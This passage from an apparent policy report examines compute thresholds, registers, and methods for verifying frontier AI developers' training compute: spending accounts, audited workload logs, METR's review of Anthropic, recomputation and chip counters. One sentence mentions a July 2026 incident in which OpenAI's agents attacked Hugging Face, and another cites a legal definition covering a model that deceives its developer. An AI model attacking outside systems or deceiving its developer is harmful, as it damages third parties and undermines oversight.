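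Regulators could also release totals without naming developers. De Mooy asks for yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the federal group has reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. A count alone would show the maintainers of a public database how many models they had missed, if the government defined what it was counting. Publishing compute totals would be riskier, because so few developers are above the threshold that each could subtract its own figure and make a fair guess at its rivals'.

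### What falls below the line

A register with a threshold is complete, by its own standard, when it includes every model above the threshold, but that standard can leave out a lot. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of its Claude releases that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models created no duties under SB 53's definition, even though some advanced the frontier. In the backslashN thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold and that Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If he is right, a Californian register would omit several generations of Anthropic's leading models but include their successors.

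Such a register would also give misleading trends. For example, a hypothetical developer might train six models in one year, using 30, 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the next year train a successor to each with 20% more compute.

| Figures in 10^25 FLOP | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, all six models | 59 | 70.8 | +20% |
| Number of models above 10^26 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Total above 10^26 | 30 | 46.8 | +56% |
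| Average above 10^26 | 30 | 23.4 | −22% |

The second-largest model grows from 9 to 10.8 and enters the register. Its entry makes the registered total grow by far more than 20% and lowers the average, although every model grew by 20%. With a threshold of 10^25, all six models would be on record in both years, and the total and the average would both show the true 20% growth.

The records leave out compute used after training, whatever the reporting threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's rule, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory approach and finds that none of them covers inference, the running of a finished model. A developer can get more from a model by having it reason for longer or try a task many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that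 makes many attempts. These numbers are hypothetical, but a developer can work this way without breaking any rule or having to file a report.

### Whether to lower the line

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026, it proposed a federal law with a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has since turned the framework into draft bill text for a few congressional offices, its head of federal affairs confirmed in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

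Sam McCandlish used the December disclosure to argue for the lower threshold. According to IT之家, he expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also blames the 10^26 threshold for the lack of regulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The threshold may not have been the only obstacle, at least in California, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, or else a model that deceives its developer in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe.

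The proposal's lower compute threshold would make more models subject to the law, but the public would still have no FLOP figures for them. The documents the proposal would require cover risks, tests and safeguards, and outside evaluators would have to keep a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. If that replaced the compute threshold, developers would lose their main legal reason for counting compute.

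The main argument for a high compute threshold is that a lower one would also cover smaller companies. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while 10^26 costs about $140 million. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, October 2024) argues for setting the threshold just above existing models, testing any model that crosses it for dangerous capabilities, and raising it again if the tests find none. A small agency could then focus on a few models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews.

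That argument rests on the assumption that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most compute, which Anthropic's disclosure has considerably weakened. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 by 2026, most of that year's Claude models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. The concern about start-ups is sounder, but a revenue or spending test addresses much of it directly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and favours regulating large developers as companies, partly because compute thresholds for models become outdated so quickly.

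*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* objects that Anthropic's version of a company test exempts a small laboratory only until it becomes a serious competitor, when it needs the kind of safety apparatus that Anthropic already has. Company tests would also leave gaps in a register, because a company with $100 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and not appear in it.

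The EU's compute threshold is easier to change than California's. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, though the Act gives no formula for doing so. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That leaves a yearly review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to send the Legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. A compute threshold is hard for outsiders to verify as long as the compute is secret. Revenue would be easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts.

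A separate set of recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for mandatory standards and outside verification throughout training and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists among them a duty to disclose how much computing power developers use to automate AI development. If legislators adopt it, that figure would cover one part of a company's development compute, and the company could report it in full without revealing how much compute was used to train any single model.

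## How an undisclosed run would show in chip and spending totals

A developer can keep a training run out of every register and database, but the run still needs chips, and someone has to buy or rent them. Outsiders can therefore look for it indirectly, by estimating how much compute the developer has and subtracting every use they know of:

available compute = training + experiments + serving customers + other internal use + idle time + unaccounted compute

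Unaccounted compute is the estimated total minus the known uses. It would include an undisclosed run, but it also includes any errors in those two figures. If outsiders overestimate the number of chips by 10%, some compute will appear to be missing even if none is.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Operators of a plutonium processing plant record how much they started with, how much came in and how much went out, and they periodically measure what is there. Inspectors call the difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". It is hardly ever zero, because no measurement is exact, so they check whether it is larger than measurement error could explain. Even with good measurements, a large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% can be off by 80 kg, while the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as possibly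 enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also relies on seals and cameras.

Compute is harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can reweigh a batch of plutonium if they doubt the first result, but a chip that trained a secret model in March looks the same in April as one that sat idle. Outsiders also lack independent measurements of most of the quantities needed to balance the accounts.

### How much compute a developer has

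Estimates of available compute start with chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. It estimates that a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running, because a chip can spend months in transit or waiting for installation after its maker books the sale. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The 4 million difference is more than twice the fleet of any single AI developer.

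Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so ownership data are of limited use for estimating how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI also uses electric power and spending to estimate this.

OpenAI's chip total is the easiest to estimate because the company published its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws to get 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is uncertain partly because it is unclear whether the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building loads. A second estimate, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending,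 gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000.

The table gives the institute's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. H100-equivalents here are based on each chip's peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
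|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its published power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

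These figures move a little between versions. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave 615,000 for the same date.

The interval for Google DeepMind is the widest because Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and products such as advertising, and doesn't publish the laboratory's share. Epoch AI thinks that share could be between a third and two-thirds. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, so one percentage point of the total is 34,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, these would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in six months.

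In a memo to its investors, OpenAI said that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. A large amount of compute missing from the accounts could explain this mismatch, but Epoch AI lists several innocent explanations, including growth late in the year and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

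Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on company statements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends them as one of several methods for verifying future agreements on AI. The data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. (TechSpot, a technology news site, mistook this for the share that was hidden.) By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The researchers estimate a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling fans, but the result can be off by a factor of two depending on fan speed. The images also don't show which jobs the chips are running.

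### What the compute is used for

Outsiders know even less about how developers use their chips. The best public evidence is the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that $2.38 billion of the 2026 total went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

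Tom's Hardware obtained the $5.93 billion by subtraction, so the figure includes experiments, idle chips and any undisclosed run without separating them. Unaccounted compute is zero only because everything left over has been given a label. A nuclear inspector would want each item measured separately, but Anthropic doesn't publish such measurements. It manages its chips as a single pool for all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

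Other developers also use a lot of compute that public records don't account for. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development. Denain and Wu had estimated that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, so most of the second half probably went to experiments and other work that leaves no public record.

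Epoch AI's estimates count the chips available to a developer but don't model how much of the time they are idle. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it probably leaves few chips unused. But if a tenth of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents had been idle for six months, that capacity could instead have performed 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Which chips to include when comparing a developer's total with its known uses is debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch AI excludes these chips but counts the equivalent ones for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Either choice is reasonable, but someone who took the total from one definition and the uses from the other would find a gap of many thousands of chips.

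### How large a run would have to be

Suppose Anthropic had secretly trained one more model in the first half of 2026, with 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of its 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run would need

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 2.4% of the $5.93 billion. The allowance for free access, for which Tom's Hardware could give only an upper limit of $640 million, is more than four times as large. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion, nearly a quarter of the $5.93 billion. A run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $14 billion, more than Anthropic's total compute bill for the half-year.

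The price, the utilisation and the number format are all assumptions. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey that found H100s renting for $1.30 an hour on long contracts. Google agreed to pay SpaceX much more, $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 an hour for each. Training in 8-bit format doubles the peak speed.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost | Share of $5.93 billion | Cost of 10^28 FLOP |
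|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 an hour, 50% utilisation, 8-bit | 28 million | $36 million | 0.6% | $3.6 billion |
| $2 an hour, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 70 million | $140 million | 2.4% | $14 billion |
| $4.50 an hour, 30% utilisation, 16-bit | 93 million | $420 million | 7.0% | $42 billion |

The smaller run is hard to detect under any of these assumptions. The result for 10^28 FLOP is less certain because, under the lowest-cost assumptions, Anthropic could have paid for such a run out of the $5.93 billion, leaving only $2.3 billion for all its other training and research.

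The true average price Anthropic paid for compute in early 2026 was probably nearer the bottom of the range. Its reported revenue and compute figures imply that it spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter. For 1.19 million H100-equivalents running for 90 days, that works out to $1.32 an hour each, or less if the fleet was growing. Prices have since risen. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was $9.86 billion, according to the research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*. The bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) describes as much more expensive than the capacity Anthropic buys under its long contracts.

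A wrong price can make compute appear to be missing. Hourly chip prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so an outsider could easily assume $2 an hour when a developer was paying $2.60. Converting $5.93 billion of spending at the lower price would overstate the developer's total by nearly 700 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 10^27 FLOP.

As a company's spending grows, a run of a fixed size becomes harder to find in its totals. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so a $140 million run would have taken almost a third of that year's budget. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent about $4.3 billion more than in the previous quarter, enough for about thirty such runs. Its contracts commit it to spending $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September. A run of 10^28 FLOP, at $14 billion, would take a fifth of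 that.

The test that nuclear inspectors use can also be applied to the chip estimates. Epoch AI's interval leaves a 5% chance that Anthropic really had fewer than 842,000 H100-equivalents, or 348,000 below the central estimate. Suppose outsiders somehow knew every use of Anthropic's chips exactly. They still couldn't treat a gap of less than 348,000 as suspicious, because an overestimate of the fleet could too easily explain it. Over six months, that many chips could perform

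348,000 × 4,380 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

A run of exactly that size would exceed the threshold only about half the time, since the estimate could also be too low. A run would have to be about twice as large, or over 4 × 10^27 FLOP, to be detected 19 times out of 20.

By the same calculation, the detection limit is about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI, 3.6 × 10^27 for Google DeepMind and 2.5 × 10^27 for Meta's laboratory. It is only 3 × 10^26 for SpaceXAI, whose data centres are unusually well documented. These limits are optimistic because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they use their chips. Rounding OpenAI's power figure to the nearest 0.1 GW could by itself hide a run of nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in half a year.

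More frequent data would make an undisclosed run easier to detect. If outsiders knew how Anthropic used its chips each month, 348,000 chips unaccounted for in one month would correspond to less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could try to avoid notice by running the job on fewer chips for longer.

### Runs that would stand out

At a large developer, then, chip and spending totals could reveal only a very large run, probably one of several times 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about a tenth of that. A run of 10^28 FLOP in six months would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the mix of chips were like OpenAI's, they would draw around 1.7 GW. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so a developer that built a new site for the run would spend about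 $64 billion. Neighbours and power companies would notice a site of that size, and it would show in satellite images, though observers might not know what it was for.

A much smaller run would stand out at a company with little compute. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost nearly all of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development compute over four quarters, and about two-thirds of Z.ai's $216 million. If either company released a model that seemed to need that much training, its accounts would be a reason to suspect that it had compute from another source or that the estimate of the model's training compute was wrong.

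Spending totals can reveal an undisclosed run only at organisations that publish accounts. A secretive organisation could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months with about 16,000 H100s, which draw some 23 megawatts. Epoch AI's data centre records leave out 56% of global compute, which could easily include a site that small. The chip purchase might be easier to detect than the building.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison is useful because two governments counted the same trade separately, which almost never happens with a developer's compute. But customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently, and the gap does not show who received the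 chips or whether anyone used them to train a large model.

A moderate undisclosed run at a large developer would not stand out in chip totals. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with an interval from 124,000 to 480,000. Behemoth used about 13% of the central estimate, and the gap between that estimate and the lower bound is almost four times the number of chips Behemoth used. Outsiders know about the run because Meta disclosed it, and the chip totals would have looked the same if it had not.

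Other evidence is more likely to expose a run of that size. The developer may release the model later or mention it for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when it charted three internal models in December 2026. Trading partners' filings can also reveal compute that a developer has not disclosed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts that Anthropic's contract to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power first became public in a SpaceX filing. Such a filing shows that the developer has more chips, but outsiders would still need to find out what it trained on them.

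Leaks have filled some of the remaining gaps. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the *Financial Times* verified them. Staff could also identify a particular run, its size and its purpose, which company totals don't show. But their claims are hard to confirm without the developer's internal logs, as the conflicting reports about Claude 3.5 Opus showed.

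## Workload logs, auditors and hardware counters

An auditor inside a company could find training runs far too small to show in its chip and spending totals, because the company's own logs list each job separately. In November 2026, two researchers described in detail how such an audit might work. By then Anthropic had published one week's figures on its use of compute and had let an outside group examine its internal data for eleven weeks. Engineers have also designed training logs and chip counters that would reduce the need for trust, but most are still only designs.

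### From a log to a published breakdown

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to be able to prove that they are slowing the development of more capable models, which supporters call pacing. Their proposal starts with a log of everything a company's chips do, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry includes basic facts such as the owner and the type of chip. An entry for a research job also links to any jobs it started, and an entry for serving a customer records whether the output is later used for training.

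An auditor or record-keeper could follow those links to collect the jobs behind a model, then add up the compute for the final run, the cumulative compute or the development compute, depending on which a law or database requires. The total would be in hours, so to get FLOP they would also need the utilisation, or would have to count operations from the code and data.

The company then converts hours on different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. This step can introduce an error even if the log is perfect. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 300,000 H100s. Training takes 45% of the company's compute if one new chip equals 2.5 H100s, but 40% if it equals 2. Both ratios might be defensible, because chips differ in memory and networking as well as speed. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the ratios they use.

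Next, the company uses AI tools and staff to sort its jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and any internal use of models that supports these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were spares, were out of service or sat in new racks that had not started work. The result might look like Dean and Larsen's example:

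| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with output later used for training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish a breakdown like this about every two weeks, after a third party had verified it. It would also publish its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. It would pick the projects at random, with each one's chance proportional to the compute it used.

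Even 30 descriptions provide a fairly strong check. If a tenth of the compute in those projects belonged in the capability category, there would be a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) that at least one description covered a misplaced project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%, but a year of fortnightly reports would include 780 descriptions and make a hit almost certain. This assumes that a reader can recognise a misplaced project from its description, which is doubtful for technical work.

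A breakdown in percentages wouldn't fill any blank cells in Epoch AI's database, because it doesn't list individual models. If the company also published its total compute, the breakdown could set an upper limit on each model's compute. For a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, 66% of two weeks' compute is about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so no run could have used more than that in those two weeks.

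### Compute outside the auditor's view

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor has two jobs: to confirm that the company used the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and to confirm that the company has no other compute.

Every line in a log can be accurate while the log as a whole is incomplete. Suppose an auditor sees a million chips and correctly finds that 200,000 of them, or 20%, do capability work. If the company has another 100,000 chips training models at a site the auditor doesn't know about, the true share is 300,000 out of 1.1 million, or 27%.

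Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development depends on this second check, including limits that don't mention compute. For example, a rule might require a company to wait some months before using a new model for its own research, but unmonitored chips could run the model from the first day. He holds these views with medium confidence. He also thinks that enforcement could work without public disclosure, as long as the auditors verify the figures. He may be right about enforcement, but forecasters would gain nothing from figures that only an auditor had seen.

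In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and concluded that monitoring known sites should remain feasible at low compute thresholds, but finding hidden ones would not. They note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months.

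For smaller sites, the proposals rely on registers of chip locations, electricity use, financial records and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor invited by the company has an easier task, because they can ask for purchase records, rental contracts and power bills and compare them with the log. These records would give the auditor an independent total, which outsiders lack when they try to check whether a developer's compute figures add up.

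The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory board brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers could already check, or could soon. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, judges that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy, and expects that a pause agreed today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The two judgements are compatible if the first applies to companies that give verifiers access to their records and the second to rival states that don't trust each other's inspectors.

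### What an error of 6% could hold

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to evade it. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. This probably means 6% of all the company's compute, which is what the disclosure divides up, but it could mean 6% of a single category. The table applies the 6% to several bases for Anthropic over six months, using the fleet at the end of 2025 and spending in the first half of 2026. It assumes that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million.

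| Basis | 6% of it | Equivalent in runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 million H100-equivalents | 71,400 chips | 4.5 |
| $8.95 billion spent on all compute | $537 million | 3.8 |
| $5.93 billion left after serving customers | $356 million | 2.5 |

On any of these readings, the error is larger than one run of 10^26 FLOP. The one exception is the last row, which falls slightly below one run under the least favourable prices from the last section, which put the cost of the run at $420 million. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so an audited breakdown could be accurate to within 6% and still have an error as large as the entire training of several such models.

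More frequent reports would make little difference. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted three months would occupy about 32,000 chips, or 2.7% of the fleet, in every fortnightly report. The audit is still a large improvement on outside estimates, which are uncertain by 348,000 chips about the size of Anthropic's fleet alone.

An error of 6% is acceptable for the proposal's purpose. Dean and Larsen compare a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities with one that has cut this to 20%, a difference much larger than the error. The log behind the published percentages is more useful than the percentages themselves for checking whether a list of training runs is complete, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would appear in it as an entry of about 70 million GPU-hours. The auditor would have to infer such a run from the totals only if the log omitted it.

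The error can arise because the auditor accepts a poor conversion ratio, overestimates idle time, puts a project in the wrong category or does not know about some of the chips. Some of these errors partly cancel out, while others, such as a wrong ratio, push every report in the same direction. A published error rate would be more useful if it were broken down by source.

### One week of figures from Anthropic

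On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called this figure conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

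If another 10% of research compute had served both purposes equally, Anthropic could have reported any safety figure from 6% to 16% for the same week's work, depending on its counting rule. The rule it chose at least works against its interest in looking safe, and Dean and Larsen propose the same one.

The 6% is a share of research compute, not of the company's total. In Dean and Larsen's example, research and development takes 68% of all compute, and the non-capability part is 4 of those 68 points, which is also about 6% of research and development. If Anthropic's proportions were similar, its safety work took about 4% of its total compute. An audit with an error of 6% of total compute could not then establish that the company had done any safety work.

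News reports disagree about what a second figure in the same release, 12%, measures. According to Soni, the safety share rose to 12% within research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the sample to 13–20 July, says 12% was the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. Readers who have only the percentages can't convert one quantity into the other. Dean and Larsen's fixed table of categories that add up to 100% would prevent this sort of confusion.

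A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run can use much of a company's research compute until it ends. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model that July. If that run was still going during the sample week, it would probably have changed the safety share, even if the company's priorities had stayed the same.

Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, so outsiders will be able to compare the snapshot with later ones, but they can do little else with it. No auditor verified the snapshot, and it includes no total in GPU-hours or sample of projects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams and would monitor key metrics such as those in the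 snapshot.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the deepest outside examination of a developer's compute data so far, though its purpose was to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the review dates as 12 August to 29 October.

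METR saw much of what an auditor of training compute would want. According to the passages that thezvi reproduces, it saw training compute metrics in many areas, the history of Anthropic's efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, improvements in utilisation, and benchmark scores for internal models. The reviewers also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

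METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

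METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is its main finding about compute, and it is useful to forecasters because anyone who had inferred a jump in Anthropic's training compute from its benchmark scores would have been wrong. But the finding doesn't show how much compute the company used or how fast that amount was growing, only that the growth had not sped up enough to explain the results.

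The report also added to the list of known models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three unreleased ones by codename: Model 2, whose training ended in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. A fourth, Unreleased 2022, stayed out of the public record for about four years. The first three may well be the internal models that Anthropic charted in December under the dates August, September and November, since each date would fall shortly after a model's training ended. If so, a database that drew on both sources could list three models as six.

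METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. No outsider could have found this, and it is the best evidence so far that a reviewer with access can correct a company's public statements. Readers still can't check the correction because the private version is unpublished.

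### Rerunning parts of a training run

METR had to work from data that Anthropic supplied. Some researchers want records that an auditor could test against the computation itself. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the idea of rerunning declared workloads to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed it in 2023.

During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records the data, settings and random choices that lead from each snapshot to the next. It also calculates a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single parameter. The developer signs and dates the hashes and gives them to the auditor. This commits the developer to one record of the run without revealing the model. Later, the auditor picks a few intervals between snapshots at random, loads the snapshot at the start of each, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares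 the result with the next snapshot.

Because the auditor chooses the intervals, a small sample is enough. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal intervals and the auditor reruns 30 of them. The reruns take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the run, and would cost about $4 million. If the records for a tenth of the intervals were false, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, by the same calculation as for the 30 project descriptions. An auditor who has confirmed the model and data this way can count the operations instead of guessing the utilisation.

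Even when the records are accurate, a rerun rarely matches the original exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between runs. To avoid false alarms, the auditor has to allow some difference between the two snapshots, but too loose a limit would miss real discrepancies.

Recomputation can confirm only the runs that a developer declares, so it needs to be combined with a count of the developer's chips to address unlogged runs. It also requires the auditor to have access to chips, the model and the training data, all of which the developer wants to protect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes solving this with devices that copy the traffic between a developer's servers to a closed auditing environment. The environment repeats some of the work and releases only a statement in a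 format that both sides have agreed on.

Mathematical proofs could eventually replace the reruns, and Anthropic has built a prototype for a narrower task. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a given model produced a given reply, without revealing the model's parameters. Anthropic's researchers and their academic and industry partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

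FlashProve covers a finished model's replies, not its training. If proofs of training had the same overhead, proving a whole run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $10 billion, and proving a random 1% of it would cost almost three-quarters as much as the run itself. Rerunning that 1% would cost 1% as much as the run, so recomputation is likely to remain the cheaper method for some time.

### Counting operations in the chip

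A counter built into each chip would avoid the need to reconstruct FLOP from other records. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design in which a separate processor monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure shows whether anyone has tampered with the device. One of their worked examples is a verifiable count of the operations in a training run spread over many chips.

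Counting is difficult because each chip's counter records only that chip's operations, and a large run uses tens of thousands of chips that may work on other jobs before and after. The system must therefore establish which chips worked together and when. A plain counter would also include operations that chips repeat to save memory, which the Frontier Model Forum excludes from training compute. Measured figures could therefore be higher than estimates for the same run, and a database that mixed the two would have a new break in its series.

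Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add hardware counters to all the leading chip designs, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. The counters would therefore cover frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. If work started in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034.

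Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Software would be faster still. Many processors can produce hard-to-fake evidence of the software they are running, and in 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using this to develop credible records of how a model was trained. The faster options rely more on the existing security of current chips.

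| Method | What it would confirm | Stage reached |
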